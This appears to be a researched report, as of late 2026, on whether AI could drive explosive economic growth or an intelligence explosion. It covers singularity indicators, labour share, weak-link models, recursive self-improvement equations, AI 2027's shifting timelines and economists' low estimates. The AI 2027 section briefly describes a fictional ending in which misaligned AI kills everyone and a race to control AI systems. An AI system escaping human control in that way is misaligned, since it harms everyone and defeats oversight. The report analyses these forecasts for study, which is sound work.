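The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital from the journal article's six tests. It omits the ease of replacing labour because nobody can estimate that reliably and often enough. It also omits unmeasured productivity for lack of regular data, but the lab plans to add it later.

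The lab dropped the test based on the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. Firms might first build many machines, which would raise it, and later get ever more output from each machine, which would lower it. Nordhaus's equations support this objection. Near his singularity, output per machine keeps rising, and even if capital is adjusted for quality, the ratio levels off.

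The new indicators include economic growth, labour productivity, real interest rates (interest after inflation) and energy use. Two others measure how much of the money spent on a product goes to the owners of capital across its whole supply chain. A factory that used only machines, themselves built from machine-made parts, would score 100%. If electronics came close to that, machines could almost reproduce themselves without workers.

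The lab rated the twelve indicators on 1 July 2026.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; capital's share along the supply chain in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; total energy use |
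| Contradictory | None |

The lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Even the six mild and strong ratings are weaker evidence of acceleration than their labels suggest, because of how the lab assigns them.

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the data tend to stray from that line. From this it simulates the range of values to expect if nothing has changed. The latest one-year average counts as mild evidence if it reaches the 80th percentile of this range, as strong evidence at the 95th, and as contradictory evidence at the 20th or below. However, the lab centres the range on the line's value in 2010 instead of extending the line to the present.

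An indicator that rises by 0.3 points every year will be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026, without any acceleration. If the 95th percentile is two points above the 2010 level, the lab rates the indicator as strong evidence. The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence of transformation. Both indicators with a strong rating are continuing their historical upward trends, according to the report's notes, and neither has accelerated.

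Even without trends, about a fifth of the 12 indicators, or 2.4, should reach the 80th percentile by chance, and as many should fall to the 20th. In fact, six reached the 80th and none fell to the 20th. This leans towards transformation, but several indicators overlap and some were already rising. The indicators that measure growth directly were all neutral.

### What a falling labour share can show

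The clearest change since July is in how income is divided between workers and capital. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus defined capital's share as the remainder, which is now 47.0%. If it rises by 0.42 percentage points a year, the rate he found for this sector, it would reach 80% in about 2105, so eleven more years of data have hardly changed the date he projected.

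The labour share was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. Most of the decline therefore happened before firms could use generative AI. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Nordhaus also cited research suggesting that part of capital's apparent gain came from housing or measurement errors. He counted all income other than workers' pay as capital income, so a firm that faces less competition and raises its prices increases capital's share even if it installs no new machines.

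Small changes in the series also need to be read with caution because the figures are revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had earlier published a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter, then the record low. It has since revised the figures back to 2021, so 53.0% can be a new record low. The revision was at least 0.2 points, more than the average yearly fall since the early 1950s. The level also depends on the definition. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income (the total income from production) in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work.

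Wages help to distinguish Nordhaus's singularity from other causes of a falling labour share. In his model, workers get a shrinking share of an economy that grows so fast that their pay soars. Real hourly compensation in nonfarm business rose by 2.2% in 2024, 1.4% in 2025 and only 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Wage growth has therefore slowed while productivity has grown at its long-run average. AI may have contributed to the fall in the labour share, but these figures look more like a shift of income away from workers than the start of explosive growth.

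### What interest rates can show

Interest rates, unlike the other indicators, depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today, so borrowers must offer more interest. If machines also become more productive, firms are willing to pay more interest on loans to buy them. The lab therefore expects real interest rates to rise before and during an explosion of growth.

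In his working paper, Nordhaus wrote that they would fall to zero. This conflicts with his model, in which each additional unit of capital produces more output than the last. The lab's version follows from his equations.

But rates could rise surprisingly little. Suppose savers see a 10% chance that growth in their incomes will jump from 2% to 30% a year in five years' time, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. Let $R$ be how many times as large their income will be in ten years. A ten-year loan then has to pay a yearly rate $r$ that satisfies

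$$\frac{1}{(1+r)^{10}} = E\!\left[\frac{1}{R}\right]$$

if savers don't otherwise prefer money now to money later. $E$ stands for the average over the two possible futures, weighted by their chances. Without the jump, $R$ is 1.22 and $r$ is 2%. With the jump, $R$ is 4.1. The weighted average gives a rate of about 2.75%, so a one-in-ten chance of an economic explosion adds only three quarters of a point. Savers still value the loan mainly for the future in which the explosion doesn't happen and they need the money.

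Heavy government borrowing, bond sales by a central bank, or a rush to build data centres that later prove unprofitable could also move interest rates by that much. People who expected a catastrophe would also have less reason to save. The mild evidence from interest rates therefore doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth, and they could be wrong if they did. A ten-year real rate of 10% or more would be much harder to explain otherwise.

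### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti offer a different explanation of why computers have changed growth so little. Their model divides production into many tasks that are all necessary. Within a task, a machine can replace a person completely, but more of one task can't easily make up for less of another. The scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, therefore limit output. For example, if software checks insurance claims instantly but an inspector still has to visit each damaged house, the number of inspectors limits how many claims the insurer can settle.

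They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They support this with a review of earlier research, which found an average of 0.3 for capital and labour, and with the falling income share of computers. Other recent estimates for capital and labour range from 0.4 to 0.7. Estimates for capital and labour should be higher than the figure for tasks, because firms can also replace workers by automating more tasks.

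In this model, growth comes mainly from shifting tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. These numbers are rough because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when each task was automated, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

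Their equations show how large the gains from automation could be. Let $\beta$ be the share of tasks that machines do. Suppose machines do them for free and without limit, and people move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at all of them. Compared with an economy in which people do everything, output per worker is then larger by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

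With $\sigma$ at 0.3, automating half of all tasks raises output 2.7-fold, automating 90% raises it 27-fold, and automating 99% raises it about 720-fold. At 100%, output has no limit. Weak links therefore don't prevent large gains, but most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

The pace of growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti's figures for American business since 1950 imply that machines took over about 1.7% of those tasks each year. For output to grow by 30% a year under the same generous assumptions, machines would have to take over about 17% a year.

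Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, and growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Even in the second, this happens only when machines take over the last "weak links", the tasks that hold back total output.

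### When machines do every task

Economists who expect explosive growth reply that weak links matter only while some tasks need people. Once machines can do every task, adding machines gets more of every task done, and output can grow in proportion to the number of machines. Jones and Tonetti accept this, since it happens in their faster simulation. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, also calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. The low elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use describes how firms combine tasks, and doesn't show that some task will always need a person.

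The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long the last tasks will take. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even Jones's fastest scenario, with growth of 13% a year by 2040, assumes that automation comes too late. The post forecasts at least 30% by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

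Past data can't settle this, because no economy has automated its last tasks. The record since 1950 is a good reason to expect slow progress from machines that do some tasks, but it gives little information about machines that could learn almost any task, including physical ones. Nordhaus saw the same difficulty in 2015, when he wrote that AI would have to read bedtime stories to children and change flat tires as well as play chess.

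### How much warning the tests would give

Nordhaus thought that the replacement of workers was far off and would "flash sufficient warning signals". That holds in his model, where capital's share climbs for decades before growth explodes. If weak links govern growth, the warning could be much shorter. Automating more tasks raises capital's share, while better machines in tasks already automated lower it. The two effects can cancel out, so the share could stay flat while machines approach the last tasks. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom (2026) wrote in the slides for a talk, *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, that an explosion and a slowdown caused by weak links would be difficult to distinguish "for many years".

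The faster growth accelerates, the less warning the growth figures provide. Suppose growth normally averages 2% a year and exceeds 5.3% only one year in twenty. If the growth rate doubles every three years, it passes 5.3% after about four years and reaches 30% after about twelve, which leaves more than seven years to react. If it doubles every year, that falls to two and a half years, and the lab's one-year averages and the delay in publishing and revising data would take up much of that time.

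Measuring the tasks that people still do could give earlier warning. If machines began to automate 5% of those tasks a year instead of 1.7%, that would be a clear break with the past well before growth reached 30%. The best long-run figures currently available for this measure are a chatbot's estimates.

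## Forecasts that AI will speed up its own development

Nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model would limit growth if machines took over the last tasks that need people. In his 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely explosive growth was by 2100. He set the threshold at 30% annual growth in world output, about ten times the recent rate.

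Like Alexander, Davidson argued that AI could restore Kremer's loop between output and ideas. If AI could do nearly any job, an economy could spend its output on more AI workers. He weighed this against the view that growth will stay near 2% a year, because rich countries have grown at about that rate for 150 years, and the view that nobody understands growth well enough to extrapolate it. He put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. A century without explosive growth would easily fit that forecast, so the forecast mainly conflicts with estimates near zero.

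In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, reviewed nine objections to forecasts of explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in physical production, the difficulty of making AI do what its developers want, and the possibility that automation will be slow. They thought most of these were unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but concluded that high confidence in it wasn't justified. They left open whether regulation would prevent it, which growth models can't predict because it depends on political choices.

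Since then the debate has turned to a smaller loop inside AI companies, the intelligence explosion that Good described. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Davidson and senior staff of the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use a better program for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of construction.

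### Why one ratio decides

Most models of this loop use an equation from growth theory:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given computer can do with it, and $E$ is the amount of research labour. $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour is proportional to the quality of the software, and the equation becomes

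$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda - \beta$$

where $c$ is a constant. The growth rate of $A$ is therefore $cA^{\varepsilon}$. When $A$ doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, while the harder ideas divide it by $2^{\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, every doubling comes sooner than the last. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the software keeps improving but at a falling rate.

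Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, $r = \lambda/\beta$, which has to be above 1 for an explosion. The ratio is easier to estimate than $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. In a period of steady progress, the growth of research labour must just make up for the rising difficulty, so that $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$ and

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

If efficiency has doubled three times while research labour has doubled twice, $r$ is 1.5. Nobody has to decide how large an idea is.

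Li and colleagues work through a case with $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, which make $\varepsilon$ 0.39 and $r$ about 1.39. They suppose that software is at first improving at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, or 15.4% a month with continuous compounding. $A$ then becomes infinite after

$$\frac{1}{0.39 \times 0.154} \approx 16.65 \text{ months}$$

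The first doubling takes 3.9 months instead of 4.5, because progress speeds up during it. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the infinite series takes the same 16.65 months in total. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the total is 19 months.

Li and colleagues call this an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that AI already does all the research, which it doesn't. The value of $\lambda$ is also surprisingly high. At 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues, however, expect additional researchers to duplicate some of each other's work, which is why economists usually cap $\lambda$ at 1. The ratio $r$ determines whether the process explodes, but how soon it does also depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the same $r$, infinity would be about 23 months away.

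### Estimates on both sides of one

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, compares published estimates of $r$ in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The estimates come from Davidson and Tom Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Each team studied how quickly one kind of software improved as research on it grew.

| Software | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Researchers |
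|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

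All these estimates come from years when people did the research and companies also bought far more computers. If larger experiments produced part of the gains, counting only researchers overstates $r$. Near the threshold of 1, small changes in $r$ greatly change the forecast. Li and colleagues turn one published interval, 0.73 to 2.09, into an illustrative distribution. In about a quarter of cases, $r$ is below 1 and progress fades. In the others, the median time to infinity is 17 months, but 15% take more than five years, because the explosion is very slow when $r$ is only slightly above 1.

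Tadepalli also objects that, under a single ratio, enough weak researchers could substitute for one brilliant one. In his model, AI must become both more efficient, so that the same computers supply more research labour, and more capable, so that it can take over tasks that people still do. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, and if capability alone improves, companies spread the same computing power over more tasks without gaining any labour in total.

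The two conditions are

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

For efficiency, $g_\nu$ is the yearly growth in the work done per unit of computing, about 2.5-fold, and $g_R$ is the growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. Their natural logarithms are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an $r_E$ of 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from the non-profit evaluator METR. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the formula, $g_h$ is the horizon's growth, and $s$, which he puts at 46%, is the share of that growth due to better software. $k$ is how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, and $\sigma$, which he sets at 0.61, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. On these assumptions,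 each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the research work that people still do, and $r_C$ is 3.45.

When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. A firmer result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, so a value estimated at 1.07 could actually be above or below 1.

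### Experiments, data and waiting

Researchers need computing power as well as ideas. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments need that much. Small experiments can miss things that matter at full scale, but developers already predict a good deal from them, and Chan and colleagues think AI researchers might learn to predict more. Tadepalli's model leaves out the need for computing power, so an explosion may be less likely than his two conditions suggest.

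Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of AI development after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can attempt problems and learn from the solutions that a computer verifies. AI research is partly like this, since a computer can measure whether a change makes a program train faster. Biology depends more on laboratory results, which are slower to obtain and noisier.

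Some tasks may stay difficult to automate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026, NBER Working Paper 35155) model software and hardware research together and find that an explosion is still possible in principle despite such tasks, if automation in both fields advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues say there is no good evidence yet on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow progress.

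The simple equation leaves out the time each cycle of improvement takes. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and an improvement can't speed up research until somebody puts it to use. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. Reaching infinity in a finite time would take infinitely many cycles, so the generation times would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough, for example by halving each time. If they can't fall below one month, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last.

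Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which any fixed delay in deployment keeps progress finite. Progress can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and the earlier values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, the logarithm of $A$ eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was 100 times as good as at the start would be 10,000 times as good about half a year later, and 100 million times as good about half a year after that. Finding out where progress levels off therefore matters more in practice than proving that it stays finite. Ord expects growth rates to rise at first, followed by fast exponential growth at the speed machines can manage, and finally a plateau.

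He also points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. It gives the number of researchers a company's computers can replace, but does not show whether AI could solve problems that no number of those researchers could. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at present running costs, one company's computers could do the work of at least millions of them. The leading companies now employ thousands.

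In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues find that the productivity gains from automating AI research have so far been too small for a self-sustaining explosion in AI progress. Chan and colleagues cite this result and add that newer systems are probably close to the level needed.

An outside observer might notice late that AI development is accelerating. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the initial pace and sees every improvement as it happens. If each improvement raises the software's quality by 1%, this observer needs an average of 6.6 months to tell acceleration from steady growth, which leaves ten months before quality becomes infinite in their scenario. If each improvement doubles quality, the observer needs more than 17 months on average, which leaves less than two. Real observers see model releases and company statements,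 which are much poorer data.

### AI 2027

The best-known dated forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates programming early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work) by about the end of that year, while China races to keep up. In one ending, AI that doesn't share human goals kills everyone in 2030. In the other, the United States slows down in time to control its systems, and a small group of executives and officials gains enormous power.

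In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after programming is automated. This timeline is based partly on a survey, which Alexander describes in a passage reproduced in *ai 2027*, a wiki page compiled from his blog. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster, and the team assumed that such gains would compound. The survey is weak evidence for so short a timeline because the respondents had to guess about helpers they had never used.

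Not all the authors expected events to move as fast as in the scenario. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but that his median had already moved to 2028. A forecaster's median can be later than their most likely year if they think long delays are possible.

Early in 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure they later put at about 75%. Counting from publication, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029 at a constant 65%, or at the end of 2028 at 75%. This would be a small delay for a forecast of such unusual events, but the calculation assumes that the later steps are possible, and the grades cover only the early ones.

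The team has revised its dates several times since.

| Date of forecast | Change or new estimate |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
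| November 2026 | The whole team thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The entries concern different milestones. An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. No company has to make either choice, so outsiders may find it hard to tell when a milestone has been reached.

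AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave later dates largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the forecasters complained that the press had exaggerated the change by comparing the team's old most likely dates with its new medians.

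By spring the forecast dates were moving closer again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

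In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They began to extrapolate two other series, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. Their main scenario of that year, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, but AI Futures Project says that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this scenario if the American and Chinese governments did not act.

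The November revision followed a METR report from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027* and contradicts the assumption behind the later dates they gave in December.

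The team's estimates moved later by years and then earlier again within twelve months. Changes this large show how little the available data constrain the date. The latest change depends heavily on a rough estimate for a single company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, agrees with its direction but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why the report changed so many minds, since the companies had been describing similar speedups for months.

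### Has AI progress sped up?

METR's time horizon seems to show an acceleration. It doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but Tadepalli calculates a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. However, more than half of the growth came from additional computing power, and buying more computers isn't the same as AI improving itself. The longest tasks in METR's collection take a person about 16 hours, and METR doesn't consider estimates beyond that reliable. The best models reached this limit in the first half of 2026, so the measure can't show how the pace changed afterwards, when AI was taking over most programming. Ord adds that even an infinite horizon would only mean that a model was perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR tests.

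Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, shows a clearer pattern of one acceleration followed by steady progress. Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026 it put the rise over the previous two years at about 14 points a year. AI research by AI can hardly have caused the acceleration, since at the start of 2025 AI still wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved. The index's scale is arbitrary, however, so progress that looks steady on it could be accelerating by another measure.

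AI's share of approved code at Anthropic passed 80% in May 2026, according to company records reported by Chan and colleagues. Anthropic also sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. The weighted share that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents were running for 3.1 working days for every working day of a human employee by mid-August, according to company records reported by Li and colleagues. Running time measures activity rather than useful results. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6, still fails some debugging problems from the company's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

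None of these figures measures the pace of progress. In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its own pace, and two months later METR estimated a speedup of about two. The findings are compatible, because METR's range starts at 1.3 and a recent doubling may not yet count as sustained. A rough calculation also suggests METR's figure is plausible. It assumes that AI does 26% of research at no cost and people move to the other 74%. Jones and Tonetti's formula then gives a 1.35-fold rise in output if no task can substitute for another, and a rise of about 2.2-fold with Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61. The 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI lies between these two results.

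But if research becomes 1.7 times as fast and stays at that speed, progress is still exponential, just at a higher rate. An explosion requires the speedup itself to keep increasing, and one estimate for one company can't show whether it does.

The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the forecasters rely on tests tidier than real work. Tests need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of what researchers do. Naam instead uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that staff gave to AI. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied, and the gap is widening.

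This is the strongest independent evidence against the scenario's pace, though it covers only a few months. Staff may also give better models messier work, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't published the same detail, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. Slower real-world growth wouldn't necessarily rule out an explosion. In Tadepalli's central case, growth in the time horizon could slow to less than a third of the rate METR's tests indicate before capability became the obstacle, since efficiency is much closer to its threshold.

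Newer reports are mixed. The personal blog post *2027* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, "High" for its ability to improve AI. It also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Both claims come from companies describing their own work. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that Astra is more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and that he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as an indicator of the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case before further training. Unlike the time horizon, it doesn't depend on finding ever longer tasks, but it gives little indication of whether a model can do research.

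### Faster research and faster growth

An intelligence explosion could happen without explosive economic growth, at least for a while. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI superior to people in every field might not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but factories would still have to make it and nurses would still have to give it to each patient.

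Forecasters who don't separate these two questions can appear to disagree more than they do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares studies whose estimates range from a few per cent more output over a decade to explosive growth. It attributes most of the difference to an assumption about the technology. AI researchers tend to expect machines that can do almost any intellectual task, while most economists estimate the effects of systems like today's.

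AI progress and economic growth have been only loosely connected so far. On Tadepalli's central estimate, AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient every year, while the world economy grows by about 3%. If the pace of AI progress doubled and stayed there, efficiency would rise about sixfold a year, but economic growth could still stay close to its present rate.

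## Economists' forecasts of modest growth from AI

Most economists expect AI progress and economic growth to stay loosely connected for decades. Forecasts of little change need to be checked against outcomes as much as forecasts of explosive growth, because they also give a number and a date and could turn out far too low.

### How Acemoglu got 0.7%

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known low estimate. In an April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.71% in total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He later lowered the ten-year figure to 0.66%.

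Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by their average cost saving. For example, if deliveries account for 2% of GDP and become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%.

Acemoglu needed four numbers. He estimated that 19.9% of the economy consists of tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. He assumed that firms would find AI worth using for 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. In those tasks, AI would cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of their total cost, so the gain in TFP is

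$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.7\%$$

Firms invest more when productivity rises, so GDP grows by more than total factor productivity (TFP). MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade. He thought even 0.7% might be too high for TFP, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for this, he lowered his TFP estimate to a little over 0.5%.

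Every input to the calculation except labour's share of costs was based on AI systems available by 2023. The list of exposed tasks came from judgements of what language models like GPT-4 could do. The 27% is the average of two results, a 40% saving of time in an experiment on writing with ChatGPT and a 14% gain among customer service agents, whose assistant used an even older model. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which found that most visual tasks were not worth the cost of automating at the time. A bakery that wants a camera to check its ingredients, for example, may have to pay for a system that does nothing else, whereas a firm can use a language model for many different tasks without building a new system for each.

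Since AI can now do far longer tasks than in 2023, all three inputs would probably be higher if someone measured them again today.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate changes to them have a large combined effect. If half of the economy is exposed, half of that is worth automating and the saving is 40%, the formula gives 5.7% over a decade, eight times Acemoglu's result. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several estimates of this kind. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, depending on how many tasks are profitable to automate and how fast firms adopt AI. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimate 0.25 to 0.6 points, allowing for the drag from industries in which AI does little.

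Critics also object to what Acemoglu left out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* examines his low result using the four ways he distinguished in which AI can raise productivity. His 0.7% covers automating tasks and helping people do them. It leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do and entirely new products, and he didn't expect AI to transform scientific research within ten years. Without faster research, his formula can only produce a one-time gain, so it can't test the argument for an explosion, which depends on AI doing research.

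### A tenth of a point in the budget forecast

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for the American Congress, expects a similarly small gain. In its February 2026 projection, it assumes that productivity will grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI (CBO 2026). *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026) reports that this adjustment adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm businesses over the coming decade. These businesses make up about three quarters of the economy, so the adjustment adds about 0.075 points a year for the whole economy, almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate.

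CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that, even with the gain from AI, potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce, will grow by only 2.1% a year until 2030 and 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. The ageing population and lower immigration slow the growth of the labour force, which offsets the help from AI.

GDP figures will not show whether CBO's adjustment of a tenth of a percentage point was right. CBO sees a two-thirds chance that growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year through 2036, a range 24 times as wide as the adjustment. Even so, by CBO's rule of thumb, which CSIS cites, the adjustment reduces deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. The reporters Lawder and Cowan point out that the adjustment also gave little support to the Trump administration, which had used the prospect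 of large productivity gains from AI to argue for lower interest rates.

Karen Dynan, former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf, and Louise Sheiner examine what larger gains would do to the budget. Their most dramatic scenario adds one percentage point a year to TFP growth and permanently displaces many workers. They call it an illustration and don't estimate its probability.

### What 69 economists expect

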